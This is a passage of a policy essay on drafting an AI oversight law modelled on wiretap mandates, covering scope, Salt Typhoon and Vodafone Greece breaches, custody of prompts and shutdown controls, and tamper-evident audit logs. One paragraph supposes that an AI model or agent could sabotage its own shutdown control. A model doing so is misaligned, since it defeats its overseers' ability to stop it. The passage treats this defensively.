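Secrecy also kept lawmakers from judging whether officials were using the power as intended. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, quoted by the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. In Parliament, Security Minister Dan Jarvis declined to answer a question about the notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple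 encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that it took nearly two years to establish officially that the notice existed, although the judges thought "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

The FCC, by contrast, published its proposal to extend the wiretap law to broadband, received thousands of pages of comments, and gave reasons that a dissenting judge could criticize in detail. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) lost its court challenge, but it was clear what the law now covered.

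The government has good reason to hide the name of a person under surveillance, who might otherwise destroy evidence, but that reason rarely applies to a rule that affects millions of customers. An AI law should make the government publish which kinds of service must have a capability, what that capability does, and its legal basis. It should let the government withhold only the technical details that would help an attacker.

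### Choosing a threshold for AI

An AI law needs a test for which models and companies it covers. Drafters usually choose among four measures, and all of them become outdated as the industry changes.

| Threshold | What makes it outdated | Who is wrongly covered or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Better methods need less computing; budgets grow | Misses capable models trained efficiently; covers ordinary ones once large training runs are common |
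| Cost of that computing | Chip prices fall; budgets grow | The same, and a fall in prices can exempt a model that has not changed |
| Revenue | The market grows and prices rise | Covers companies with harmless but popular products; misses new or free models |
| Capability | Models improve; tests become too easy | Eventually covers almost every model if the test stays the same |

A computing threshold is useful because a developer can calculate how much computing a model will need before training starts. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and evaluators may disagree even then. But computing is only a proxy for danger. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given ability, a model below the threshold can be as dangerous as an earlier one above it. A sensible law would use computing to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which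 ones are subject to the full duty. Evaluators should also be able to require testing of a smaller model if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses cost and revenue to set its scope. Its $100 million cost test depends on the "prevailing market price of cloud computing", without specifying a date. If that means the current price, a model that needed $120 million of computing would no longer be covered after prices fell by a fifth, even if millions of people still used it. Using the price on the day training ended would solve this.

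To keep the definitions of covered companies and covered technology current, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update them within 90 days and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities, any national security need to cover more companies, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the new figures, so the $500 million revenue test that reassures smaller companies today might last only three months.

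This power is much wider than the FCC's under CALEA's replacement clause, and courts would find it harder to restrain. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule of deference behind the 2006 decision, so regulators can no longer rely on an ambiguous statute in the same way. But that ruling does little to limit an official when Congress explicitly lets them rewrite a definition. A safer clause would let the Secretary exempt companies freely and adjust the figures within a fixed range, such as half to double the original, but leave any further expansion of coverage to Congress.

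### From catastrophe to ordinary offences

A law can also grow by taking on new purposes. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act justify it by citing cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. An emergency order would require a "covered incident", a term the Secretary cannot redefine. But companies would have to build a capability broader than these emergencies require. They would need to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service".

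The clause does not require the violation to be serious, so it could apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write advertisements for an unlicensed food stall. The reference to terms of service goes further, because companies write those terms and may forbid things that are legal. Suppose a provider bans political campaigning, and volunteers use its model to draft letters against the government's immigration policy. The Secretary, whose department enforces that policy, could identify the letters as a pattern of use that risks breaking the provider's terms.

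Read strictly, the clause requires the company to have the tool but does not let the Secretary order the suspension. The separate power to give orders applies only after a covered incident, so the bill is not a general censorship power.

Even so, it would give an official a recognised role in flagging accounts for ordinary breaches, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might treat a suggestion as an order. The First Amendment forbids officials to coerce a company into silencing its users. But a volunteer whose account stopped working would probably assume the company had acted alone, and so would have no reason to sue the government. A later Congress could also turn the suggestion into an order by adding one sentence to the law, since the tool would already be in place.

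Companies need to suspend fraudsters and spammers, but they can do that without the Secretary. The bill should limit the Secretary's role to covered incidents and a short list of serious crimes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and remove the reference to terms of service. It should also forbid officials from using the capability because of opinions a user expresses, and require the company to tell suspended users, once it is safe, that the government was involved.

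### Limits on later expansion

Legislators have several ways to keep a duty close to its original purpose. CALEA's extension to broadband is a useful test of them.

| Limit | What it does best | How it can fail | Effect it would have had in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | Keeps the power away from minor offences and lawful speech | Legislators keep adding to the list | None, because police were investigating the same crimes |
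| Sunset date | Makes legislators vote again | Renewal becomes routine | A debate in Congress, which might have approved broadband anyway |
| Public counts of use | Show whether officials use the power as promised | Totals hide bad individual decisions | Better evidence, if the counts had included failed wiretaps |
| Amendment only by the legislature | Stops officials from widening the duty themselves | The law falls behind technology | No extension without a vote |

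The 1968 wiretap statute allows wiretap orders only for listed crimes, and Congress has lengthened the list many times. Such a list still helps, because each addition needs a public vote. For AI services, a list should limit both the reasons for an order and how officials may use the records they obtain. Otherwise an authority could demand a user's prompts to investigate a planned attack and then use them to prosecute unrelated minor offences.

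Sunset dates have a mixed record. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, renewed them repeatedly and let some lapse in 2020. An expiry date also limits a design duty less than a legal power, because the equipment remains after the law ends. An AI statute should therefore require companies to remove any connection or database they built only to comply when it expires. Neither CALEA nor the AI Kill Switch Act has a sunset clause.

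The bill requires the Secretary to report to Congress after each emergency order, but sets no deadline and does not require the report to be public. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws any non-public information that companies submit. This exemption is reasonable for security details, but the public should at least learn each year how many orders the Secretary issued, on what grounds, and how many accounts they affected. The count should include informal requests to suspend accounts, since the public would otherwise have no record of them.

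Leaving every change to Congress would best protect against the kind of growth that CALEA underwent, but Congress can take years to act, and a dangerous new kind of service might remain outside the law in the meantime. A compromise would let the regulator extend the duty for one year after publishing evidence of specific cases in which the existing law had failed. The extension would end unless Congress voted to keep it. Under this rule, the Justice Department would have had to provide evidence of specific failed wiretaps before the FCC could extend CALEA to VoIP or broadband in 2005, and neither extension would have lasted more than a year without a vote in Congress.

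## Protecting the capability from intruders

Legal limits on who may use a capability do not stop someone who breaks in. Since 2009, hackers have accessed records of American surveillance at an email provider, telephone carriers and the FBI. Officials or news reports have linked each break-in to China, though the evidence is stronger for some than others.

### Three break-ins

Google noticed in December 2009 that hackers had entered its network from China, and it announced the intrusion the next month. The most sensitive thing they reached became public only in 2013, when current and former officials described it in a Washington Post story, quoted by Landau, as "a sensitive database with years' worth of information about U.S. surveillance targets". It remains unclear how many targets the database listed and how much the hackers learned from it. CALEA did not require Google to build the database,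 since the law exempts email services. Google would have had such records just from receiving legal orders about its users.

Salt Typhoon was a far larger operation. *‘Salt Typhoon’ Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025) dates its start to 2019. American investigators began work on it only in the late spring or early summer of 2024, according to *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024), and the Wall Street Journal made it public that October. By December, the hackers had got into about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. The White House had confirmed nine American victims by the end of that month. *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts* (Tucker, 2024) reports that the ninth was found after the government told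 companies how to search their networks for the intruders. Later accounts also name Viasat, Charter and Windstream as victims.

T-Mobile did better than most because it caught the hackers early. Its security staff had spent months looking for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, the company's security chief and three colleagues went there and cut its cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

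In an appeal for tips, the FBI (2025) listed three things that the hackers took:

- Call logs, which are metadata. The official figure is more than a million call records.
- The content of some private communications. The hackers targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump, who was then a presidential candidate. Earlier press reports put the number at about 150.
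- "Select information" about people whose communications American agencies had asked for under court orders. The FBI and CISA had first confirmed this in November 2024.

The last item is the smallest and may be the most damaging. An FBI official told reporters that the hackers had entered carriers' CALEA systems, which handle orders against suspected foreign agents as well as ordinary criminals. The official would not say which intelligence orders the hackers had seen. If they saw all of them, China would know which of its agents the United States had discovered and which it had missed. Landau compares that loss to putting Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, in charge of the FBI's work against Russian spies.

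Much about the campaign is still unknown. In December 2024 officials could not say how many Americans it had affected or whether the hackers had left the carriers' networks. Many of the systems they entered had not kept proper logs, so investigators may never be able to reconstruct everything the hackers did.

The third break-in was at the FBI, which on 17 February 2026 began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified system that stored the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, the intrusion exposed the phone numbers of people the bureau was monitoring. The Justice Department classed the intrusion as a "major incident", a legal category for serious breaches of federal systems, and notified Congress. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks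 a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal identifying information.

The FBI said that the intruders had gained access through a third party, but did not name it or say how many phone numbers the intruders saw. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm one. A foreign intelligence service could check a stolen list against the numbers of its own agents, even though a phone number does not by itself identify its user.

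Researchers had warned for years that wiretap technology was poorly protected. Blaze and his students showed in 2005 that wiretapping systems had several vulnerabilities. In 2010, IBM researcher Tom Cross found multiple security problems in a published design for intercepting internet traffic.

### Did the wiretap mandate cause the 2024 break-ins?

Landau wrote in November 2024 that the Salt Typhoon breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA. In a 2025 interview, she said that the hackers had exploited vulnerabilities that stem directly from the law, according to JED's *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025). Schneier records that Blaze told Congress something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable". Reason (2024) quotes two EFF writers who went further, saying the hackers had apparently used the carriers' path for police access.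 FBI officials, by contrast, have mostly blamed ordinary security failures.

These statements mix up the claim that the mandate gave the intruders a way in with the claim that it made what they could reach once inside more valuable. A sceptic could reject both claims and hold that the carriers would have suffered much the same break-in without CALEA.

The best public evidence is against the idea that the mandate let the hackers in, though it covers only part of the campaign. If it had, we would expect them to have entered through the wiretap systems or the connections to them. In December 2024 the FBI official said that the wiretap systems were not necessarily the entry point "in all cases". At two of the victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers had explored other parts of the network first and then moved to the CALEA system.

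Other official accounts also suggest that the hackers got in by ordinary means. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) quotes an official who said that many of the ways in matched existing weaknesses in carriers' equipment. That month, American and allied agencies advised carriers to use stronger passwords and a separate network for managing equipment, which any large company would need whether or not it had to support wiretaps. CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports a speech by Michael Machtinger, a senior cyber official at the bureau, who said that "the most basic vulnerabilities" still let intruders in. He said that foreign spies sometimes use sophisticated tools, but that the FBI had not seen this in Salt Typhoon.

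Several other explanations exist, but none is well established. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, inferred from the wording of the first news story that the hackers had broken into one of the intermediary firms that connect carriers with agencies. Landau also thought this possible. If so, CALEA would be much more directly responsible, because these firms exist to help carriers comply with it. But the FBI later described hackers exploring the victims' own networks, which does not support this explanation, at least for those two victims.

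In August 2026 a House committee pointed to equipment that three Chinese state-owned carriers had left in American data centres after regulators shut them out of the market. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, notes that the committee did not consider its evidence definitive. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the Salt Typhoon hackers had used an old telephone signalling system for early reconnaissance but not to break in. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, also reports that the government kept secret a 2022 warning about weaknesses in the networks.

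The mandate could still have helped the hackers once they were inside the network. No official has explained how they obtained the audio of calls. If they switched on the carriers' own interception functions, CALEA supplied the tool, even though it did not give them access to the network. Intruders in Greece had earlier used a mobile network's interception functions against the country's leaders. But hackers with deep access to a carrier might have other ways to copy a call, and the carriers have not published enough to show which method was used. Landau did not have the FBI's account of how the hackers had moved around, which came out three weeks after her article.

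There is much stronger evidence that surveillance records made the carriers more valuable to attack. At two of the carriers, the hackers got in elsewhere and then moved on to the CALEA system, and the FBI has confirmed that they copied information about court-ordered requests. The break-ins at Google and the FBI show the same interest in surveillance targets.

CALEA is only partly to blame for creating that prize, however. A carrier that carries out wiretaps needs some record of whose line to tap, whether or not a law dictates its network design. Pacific Bell kept such records in the 1980s, and Landau recounts that the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into them years before CALEA passed. Google also had a list of targets, though it wasn't subject to the mandate. CALEA's contribution seems to have been concentrating the orders in central systems.

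The sceptic is right about how the campaign started and probably about its main purpose. The FBI official said the hackers had "much broader" aims than the wiretap systems, and the bureau later notified about 600 companies that the hackers had shown interest in them. Spies would have wanted the phone records of Washington officials even if no carrier had ever installed a wiretap function. But the hackers also copied court-order information, which the sceptic's view cannot explain. Without CALEA, those records might have been scattered among local offices, and a thief would have had to find each one.

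The public evidence does not support Landau's "almost certainly" if she means that the wiretap systems let the hackers in, but it does support the more modest claim that surveillance records gave them something extra to steal. That is enough to worry someone drafting an AI law. Machtinger's advice was to "lock the doors inside the house" as well as the front door. An AI rule would likewise need to secure both the company's outer defences, to close the ordinary ways in, and the oversight mechanism itself, which an intruder could otherwise reach once inside.

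### Landau's safeguards

Landau gives three examples of technical requirements for wiretap systems, all of which assume that an intruder may already be inside the company.

1. Keep the control software as separate as possible from other applications. An intruder who takes over the billing system or an employee's laptop then has another barrier to get through. At the two victims that the FBI described, this barrier was either missing or too weak.
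2. Require hardware tokens. An employee has to have a small physical device to log in, so a stolen password is not enough.
3. Require two people to grant access. One employee might enter the details of a wiretap and a second approve it from a different account. An intruder would have to take over both accounts, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

Each of these safeguards has gaps. Separation can never be complete, because the control software has to send instructions to the network and somebody has to deliver the results. A token protects the login page but does not help if a software flaw lets an intruder avoid logging in. The two-person rule depends on the second person reading the request, and people who approve fifty routine requests a week may stop reading them.

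The two-person rule needs to cover more than new wiretaps, because an intruder may be able to copy records of existing orders without activating a wiretap. If one database administrator can export all the records, an intruder with that administrator's account can do the same. A drafter could require that no single account be able to activate the capability, export its records in bulk or change who has access. An inspector can test this by attempting each action from a single account.

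This would go well beyond CALEA, which requires only one carrier employee to activate a wiretap. Landau's call for specialists to regularly attack wiretap systems also has a precedent at Google. After the intrusion it disclosed in 2010, Google had its own engineers try to break into its systems, and Landau credits the practice with helping to keep the company's data secure.

The FBI break-in shows that a carrier's safeguards don't protect records once they leave the carrier. By February 2026 the pen register results were on the bureau's own system, which the intruders reached through another organisation. The same security requirements have to apply to everyone who holds the records, including the receiving agency and its contractors.

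### What an intruder would want from an AI company

An AI oversight duty could create or enlarge three targets for intruders: a store of prompts, a list of watched accounts, and the shutdown control. The first two are valuable because they are secret, and the third because of what it can do.

An intruder would gain more from a store of prompts than from anything the carriers had. Salt Typhoon took more than a million call records but obtained the content of communications from a much smaller group of people. One likely reason is that carriers do not normally record their customers' calls, so a spy has to listen while a call is happening. A model provider that stores prompts already has a record of its users' conversations. An intruder with access for one afternoon could copy a month of them, including conversations that took place before the intruder became interested in the people involved.

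A list of watched accounts might be small, but it would be very useful to the people on it. A fraud ring could see which of its accounts the provider suspected, abandon those and keep using the others. A foreign intelligence service could learn which of its operations investigators had noticed, as it could from a list of wiretap orders. An intruder able to edit the list could quietly remove an account. A leak would also harm innocent people, such as a crime novelist whom the software had marked as a possible poisoner, because most automatic flags are false alarms.

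The danger with the shutdown control is that an intruder will use it, since it holds no secrets worth reading. A telephone break-in from 1997 is therefore more relevant here than Salt Typhoon. Landau describes how a teenager got into a telephone switch in Massachusetts and damaged its data. The switch did not require authentication, and its designers had assumed that only authorised people would reach it. The regional airport at Worcester lost the use of its main radio transmitter and control tower and had to close for six hours. The harm was small because the airport was not busy, but an attacker who stopped a widely used model could affect hospitals and banks all over the world.

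An intruder could also sabotage the control so that it fails when needed, and the company might not find out without testing it. The intruder could be the AI model itself, or an agent running on it. Landau's separation rule should therefore keep the company's own AI agents away from the shutdown system, even if they help run everything else.

A company cannot undo the theft of a conversation, so it has to protect prompts and watch lists beforehand. If an intruder stops a model, the company can restart it, provided that the intruder has not also locked out its staff. The company should therefore keep a separate way to restore service, with its own accounts and tokens, and practise using it.

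### Who should hold each one

A legislature could leave these things with the model provider, give them to a government agency or hand them to an intermediary, such as a specialist firm that serves many providers.

| Target | Kept by the provider | Kept by government | Kept by an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | No extra copy; a break-in exposes one company's users | An extra copy; a break-in could expose every company's users | An extra copy; a break-in exposes the users of all its clients |
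| List of watched accounts | Shows which accounts it is watching, but need not show why | Could show names, reasons and links between companies | Shows accounts at many companies, with little reason to keep them together |
| Shutdown control | An intruder could stop one company's models | An intruder could stop several companies' models | An intruder could stop all its clients' models |

Government custody has a poor recent record. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that seven months after the pen register breach, thieves took data showing which FBI employees worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. In November the bureau was investigating an apparent hack of the national criminal justice database it runs for police forces, according to *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*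 (SecurityWeek, 2026). *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times story from early December, which says that hackers tied to China were probably behind intrusions into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, and that the hackers used an advanced AI hacking tool. Some of these cases are still under investigation, and companies get hacked too, but these cases make it hard to argue that giving records to an agency makes them safer.

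Supporters of a central store might answer that one well-guarded system is safer than ten mediocre ones. If ten providers each had 10 million users and a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their stored prompts to a thief, thieves would take the prompts of 2 million users a year on average. A single government store for all 100 million users, with a 1 per cent chance of a break-in per year, would lose the prompts of 1 million users a year on average.

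That comparison works only if the central store replaces the others. Providers would still keep recent prompts to check for abuse, so the government's copy would add to the existing risk, bringing the average to 3 million. The 1 per cent figure is also optimistic, because a store ten times as large would attract more determined thieves, who would get everyone's conversations at once if they succeeded.

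Prompts should therefore stay with the provider, or in the customer's own storage where companies already offer that. An authority should receive only the records that a particular order covers, and it should have to delete them once they are no longer needed for the case. Otherwise the authority will slowly build the central store that the law was meant to avoid.

The watch list is harder to place because the investigating authority and the provider both need part of it. The authority has to know why an account is under suspicion, but the provider only has to know which account to watch and until when. The authority could keep the names and reasons, and send the provider an account number and an end date. If the provider listed these with the accounts it monitors for its own purposes, without marking which were which, a thief could not easily tell whom the government was investigating. Proof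 that each request was lawful would then have to be kept in a separate, better protected record.

Intermediaries can help small providers, which may receive two or three orders a year and have nobody on duty at night. Small carriers use them for the same reason. But one break-in at an intermediary can affect every client, and the FBI's experience in 2026 shows that intruders can get in through an outside organisation even when their main target is a federal agency. An intermediary is safest if it stores as little as possible. It could check that an order is genuine, pass it to the provider and delete its copy, without holding prompts or being able to stop a model.

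The provider's staff should keep control of the shutdown mechanism, with no direct connection for officials. Landau's two-person rule would fit well here if it were stricter for actions that affect more people. One employee can suspend a suspected fraudster, because a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse and requiring a second approval for each of a thousand suspensions would waste effort. Stopping a whole model should take two people from different teams, each with a hardware token.

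That rule could delay an emergency shutdown if a dangerous model must be stopped at night and one of the two approvers can't be reached. Several people on each team should therefore be able to approve a shutdown, and two of them should always be on call. The company should also have a manual method that still works if an intruder, or the model, has taken over the control software. T-Mobile's staff needed only to cut one cable, but a large AI service may run in dozens of buildings. Its provider would need trained people at each of them who know what to disconnect and whose order to accept.

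## Recording every use so that misuse can be found

A technician disconnects a machine in the same way whether the order is genuine or forged. Investigators can tell which it was only if somebody recorded who gave the order, on what authority and what it covered. Vodafone's Greek network had no such record of wiretaps in 2004, when unknown intruders began tapping the prime minister's mobile phone. The tapping continued for about seven months.

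### The Vodafone Greece taps

The intruders installed unauthorised software in three of the company's switches in August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics. It copied the calls of about 100 customers to 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders could listen. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior military officers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructed the case from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, technical documents and interviews.

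The intruders could use a wiretap that was already built into the switches. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer, supplied its interception capability in two parts: software inside the switch that copied calls, and a management system in which a carrier employee entered each court order and which kept a list of them. Vodafone received the call-copying software with a general upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management system. Greece's decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, and Vodafone ordered the management system that October. For more than two years, Vodafone's switches could tap calls, but the company had no list of lawful taps to check actual taps against.

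When both parts are installed, an auditor can compare the orders in the management system with the taps in the switch. A tap without an order is probably illegal. But the missing management system might not have exposed these intruders by itself, because their software kept its target numbers out of the switch's official register and hid from the technicians who maintained the switch. An auditor who relied on that register might have found nothing wrong. The list of active taps has to come from evidence that an intruder in the switch cannot alter. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest using a separate monitoring computer. They also suggest searching call records, which telephone companies already analysed for marketing, for numbers that received calls whenever the tapped phones were in use.

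The intruders gave themselves away on 24 January 2005, when they updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through, which led a switch to generate fault reports. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's staff found the tapped numbers in snapshots that the switch regularly saved of its own programs and data, mainly for recovery after a failure. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that the logs that matter in such a case may have no security purpose.

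Ericsson warned Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and four days later the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered its removal. Prevelakis and Spinellis believe the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders and deprived the police of their chance to locate the prepaid phones. They may be right, but by their timeline those phones made no calls after 4 March, so the intruders could already have known they had been discovered. Koronias also had a good reason to hurry, because the intruders could keep listening to the prime minister's calls until the software was removed.

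The loss of records is harder to excuse:

- The switches kept their logs of staff commands for only five days, because Vodafone gave priority to billing data, which needed the same storage space.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the switches' management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and the company had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
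- Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books at one site when their six-month retention period ended. The last person to access the switch before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

Koronias told the prime minister's office instead of the Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE), the independent body responsible for such cases. ADAE found out nearly a year later, at the same time as the press, according to *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece* (2006) by EDRi, a digital-rights network. EDRi saw the affair as proof that built-in surveillance functions invite abuse.

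In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network, as The Independent reported in *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*. The telecoms regulator added a €19.1 million fine the following October, according to Belic (2007), *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*. But the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, cancelled the larger fine because ADAE had held its hearing in private. According to ADAE's annual report, *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων 2010*, the ruling also delayed its cases against other companies, because the law still required closed meetings. The 2012 report lists a new penalty against Vodafone for breaching communications privacy. The intruders had not been identified when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case, but in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a suspect they linked to the US National Security Agency.

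### Comparing two lists

Suppose a carrier has ten current wiretap orders on file, but an auditor obtains a list of the running taps and counts twelve.

| Taps running | Matching order on file? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Lawful, if the dates and the type of surveillance also match |
| 1 | No, the order expired last Friday | An employee forgot to turn the tap off |
| 1 | No, and there never was one | A clerical error, a dishonest employee or an intruder |

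The auditor has to match the numbers one by one, because comparing totals can miss unauthorized taps. If staff had failed to activate two of the lawful taps, the carrier would have ten orders and ten taps, but two of those taps would still have no valid order.

Somebody also has to investigate even small mismatches. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at an American laboratory, looked into a 75-cent accounting error. After ten months of work, much of it reading logs, he tracked down a German programmer who was selling defence secrets to the KGB.

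The list of wiretap orders and the list of taps have to come from separate systems. If one database held both, an intruder who got into it could add a tap and a forged order together, and the auditor's counts would still match. With separate systems, the intruder would have to break into both and make matching changes.

The auditor should run neither system. An employee who controls the switch could leave an illegal tap off the list, and one who keeps the orders could write a backdated order to cover it. The agency is also a poor choice of auditor, because its officers may have asked for a tap without an order.

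The comparison has to be frequent and cover past taps as well as current ones. An annual check of current taps each December would miss one that ran from February to November. A weekly check against reliable evidence might have ended the Greek taps after one or two weeks instead of about 30.

### What an activation record should hold

The FCC requires American carriers to record each interception's telephone number, start time and type, along with the officer who presented the order, the person who signed it and the employee in charge. The rules also cover unauthorised interceptions, but an employee who taps a phone illegally is unlikely to record it. An AI provider's systems should therefore create a record automatically whenever someone uses the oversight mechanism.

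Every activation record should contain the order's number and expiry date, the official who requested the action, the employees who approved it and carried it out, the target, and the start and end times. Some other details to record depend on the action.

| Action | What else to record | What an auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| An agency queries stored prompts | The dates searched, the number of conversations supplied, who received them | An order for one week of prompts produced a year of them |
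| An agency has an account flagged | The legal ground, the review date, everyone who looked at the results | The flag is still active a month after it should have ended |
| An agency has a model throttled | The speed before and after, the customers affected, when service returned | The model slowed down two hours before anyone signed the order |

The record should include requests that the provider refused and informal requests made without an order, which might otherwise look like the company's own decisions. It should leave out the prompts, or it would become a second store of private conversations.

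The auditor then needs an independent way to learn what happened. For queries, the prompt database can log every read, with the log controlled by a different team from the one that handles government requests. For throttling, customers' own measurements would be enough. If a hospital's software shows that summaries took ten times as long on Tuesday night, the provider should have either an activation record or a technical explanation.

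Current proposals do little to make governments record their own use of oversight mechanisms. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to Congress, but these would come from the office that gave the orders and would not cover requests that never became orders. The EU's AI Act is stricter about one police use of AI, the identification of people in recorded footage. Police must document each use in the case file, show that record to regulators on request and report their use every year. An AI oversight law could impose the same duties on any agency that queries logs, flags accounts or orders a shutdown.

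### Who keeps the second copy

Vodafone's visitors' books had a partial second copy. One of its switches stood on the campus of Intracom Telecom, a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson, so visitors had to sign in with both companies. After Vodafone destroyed its book, investigators had only Intracom's, which did not record visits by Intracom's own staff. No conclusive evidence links those staff to the taps, but investigators could not use the book to rule them out. Someone outside the group being logged should keep the second copy.

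Greece also offers a better model. ADAE receives a sealed copy of every order that lifts the secrecy of someone's communications, so that it can check whether officials followed the law. A country could do the same for AI, with the court or an independent inspector keeping the orders and the provider keeping the activation records. Neither side would hold both, and the inspector could compare the orders with the activation records.

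The inspector also has to know that nobody has edited the provider's records. American wiretap law handles this with a physical seal. When an order expires, investigators must give the recordings to the judge for sealing, and prosecutors who cannot explain a missing seal may not use them as evidence. A tamper-evident log does something similar for computer records:

1. The provider's system writes an entry, such as "order 118, account 5520, prompts from 1 to 7 May".
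2. It runs the entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different code.
3. It calculates the next entry's code from that entry's text and the previous code together. In symbols, *c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *c*ₙ its code and *H* the hash function.
4. Every hour, the provider sends its latest code to the inspector.

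If an employee later changes account 5520 to 5521 in the first entry, that entry's code changes, and so does every code after it. The inspector can recalculate the codes and see that the result no longer matches the one on file. The outside copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log could otherwise change an entry and recalculate the codes to match. The inspector needs to store only a few dozen characters an hour, and anyone who stole them would learn practically nothing about the targets.

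This method cannot detect entries that the system never wrote, so the inspector still has to compare the log with other evidence. It also leaves up to an hour in which someone could change the newest entries unnoticed.

Activation records are small, so a provider can keep them far longer than prompts. Ten years would be reasonable, because misuse may come to light only after a change of government. Five days of logs were almost useless for investigating taps that lasted seven months. The law should also require the provider to stop all routine deletion of these records as soon as anyone suspects misuse, and to tell the independent inspector first, rather than a minister.

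### Telling the people affected

Comparing lists catches surveillance that nobody authorised, but not surveillance under an order that an official obtained for a bad reason, because the paperwork will match. The person under surveillance is often best placed to recognise the bad reason, but first has to find out about the surveillance.

American wiretap law requires the judge to ensure that the people named in an order are notified within 90 days after it ends. They must be told that the order existed, when it ran and whether anyone intercepted their communications. The judge can postpone the notice for good reason.

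In Greece, ADAE could once tell people who asked that they had been under surveillance, provided the surveillance had ended and telling them would not harm an investigation. In March 2021 parliament barred it from doing so in national-security cases. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional* (2024) reports that the Council of State ruled the ban unconstitutional in April 2024. A member of the European Parliament who led a Greek party had brought the case to see the order for his own surveillance, according to FRA's *Greece / Council of State / Case No. 465/2024* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental-rights agency. In March 2026 the same court ordered the intelligence service to give it the surveillance file on Thanasis Koukakis, an investigative journalist whose phone the state had tapped, according to To Vima's *Greece's Top Court Orders Intelligence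 Agency to Open Spy Files* (2026). Because the surveillance was official, ADAE could have compared every order with every tap in such a case and found nothing wrong.

The American rule would suit queries of stored AI prompts. Within 90 days of the order's end, the provider would tell the user which agency had received the conversations, which dates they covered, and how to complain. Only a judge should be able to delay the notice, by 90 days at a time, so that secrecy ends unless someone keeps justifying it. If the provider doesn't know who the user is, as with the letting agency's tenants, its business customer would have to pass on the notice.

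The rule for notifying users about flags should be narrower. Most automatic flags are mistaken, so telling every flagged user would alarm many harmless people and warn the few real criminals. Notice should be compulsory once an official has received a user's data or a flag has led to the user losing access to the service. Users of a throttled model can be told immediately, because they have already noticed the change.

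### Publishing totals

The annual American wiretap report is a good model because it has two sources. Judges report the orders they sign and prosecutors report the results, so the courts' administrative office can see when a report from one has no matching report from the other.

Companies also publish counts of government requests for user data. Google began in 2010, and other technology and telephone companies followed. Outsiders can roughly compare these counts with the official ones. In 2015, the lawyer Albert Gidari pointed out that the four largest American mobile carriers had together reported about three times as many wiretaps for 2014 as the courts had. The difference does not prove that any were illegal, because one order can cover several phones and go to several carriers. But nobody could tell from the published figures whether any were. An AI law should make agencies and providers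 count the same thing, such as accounts affected, over the same period.

Totals can also show how fast the use of a power is growing. ADAE's *ΕΠ ΑΔΑΕ 2011* records 3,472 new national-security orders in Greece that year, up from 2,281 in 2010 and 1,061 in 2009. The figures don't show why the number rose, but they gave parliament good reason to ask about the increase.

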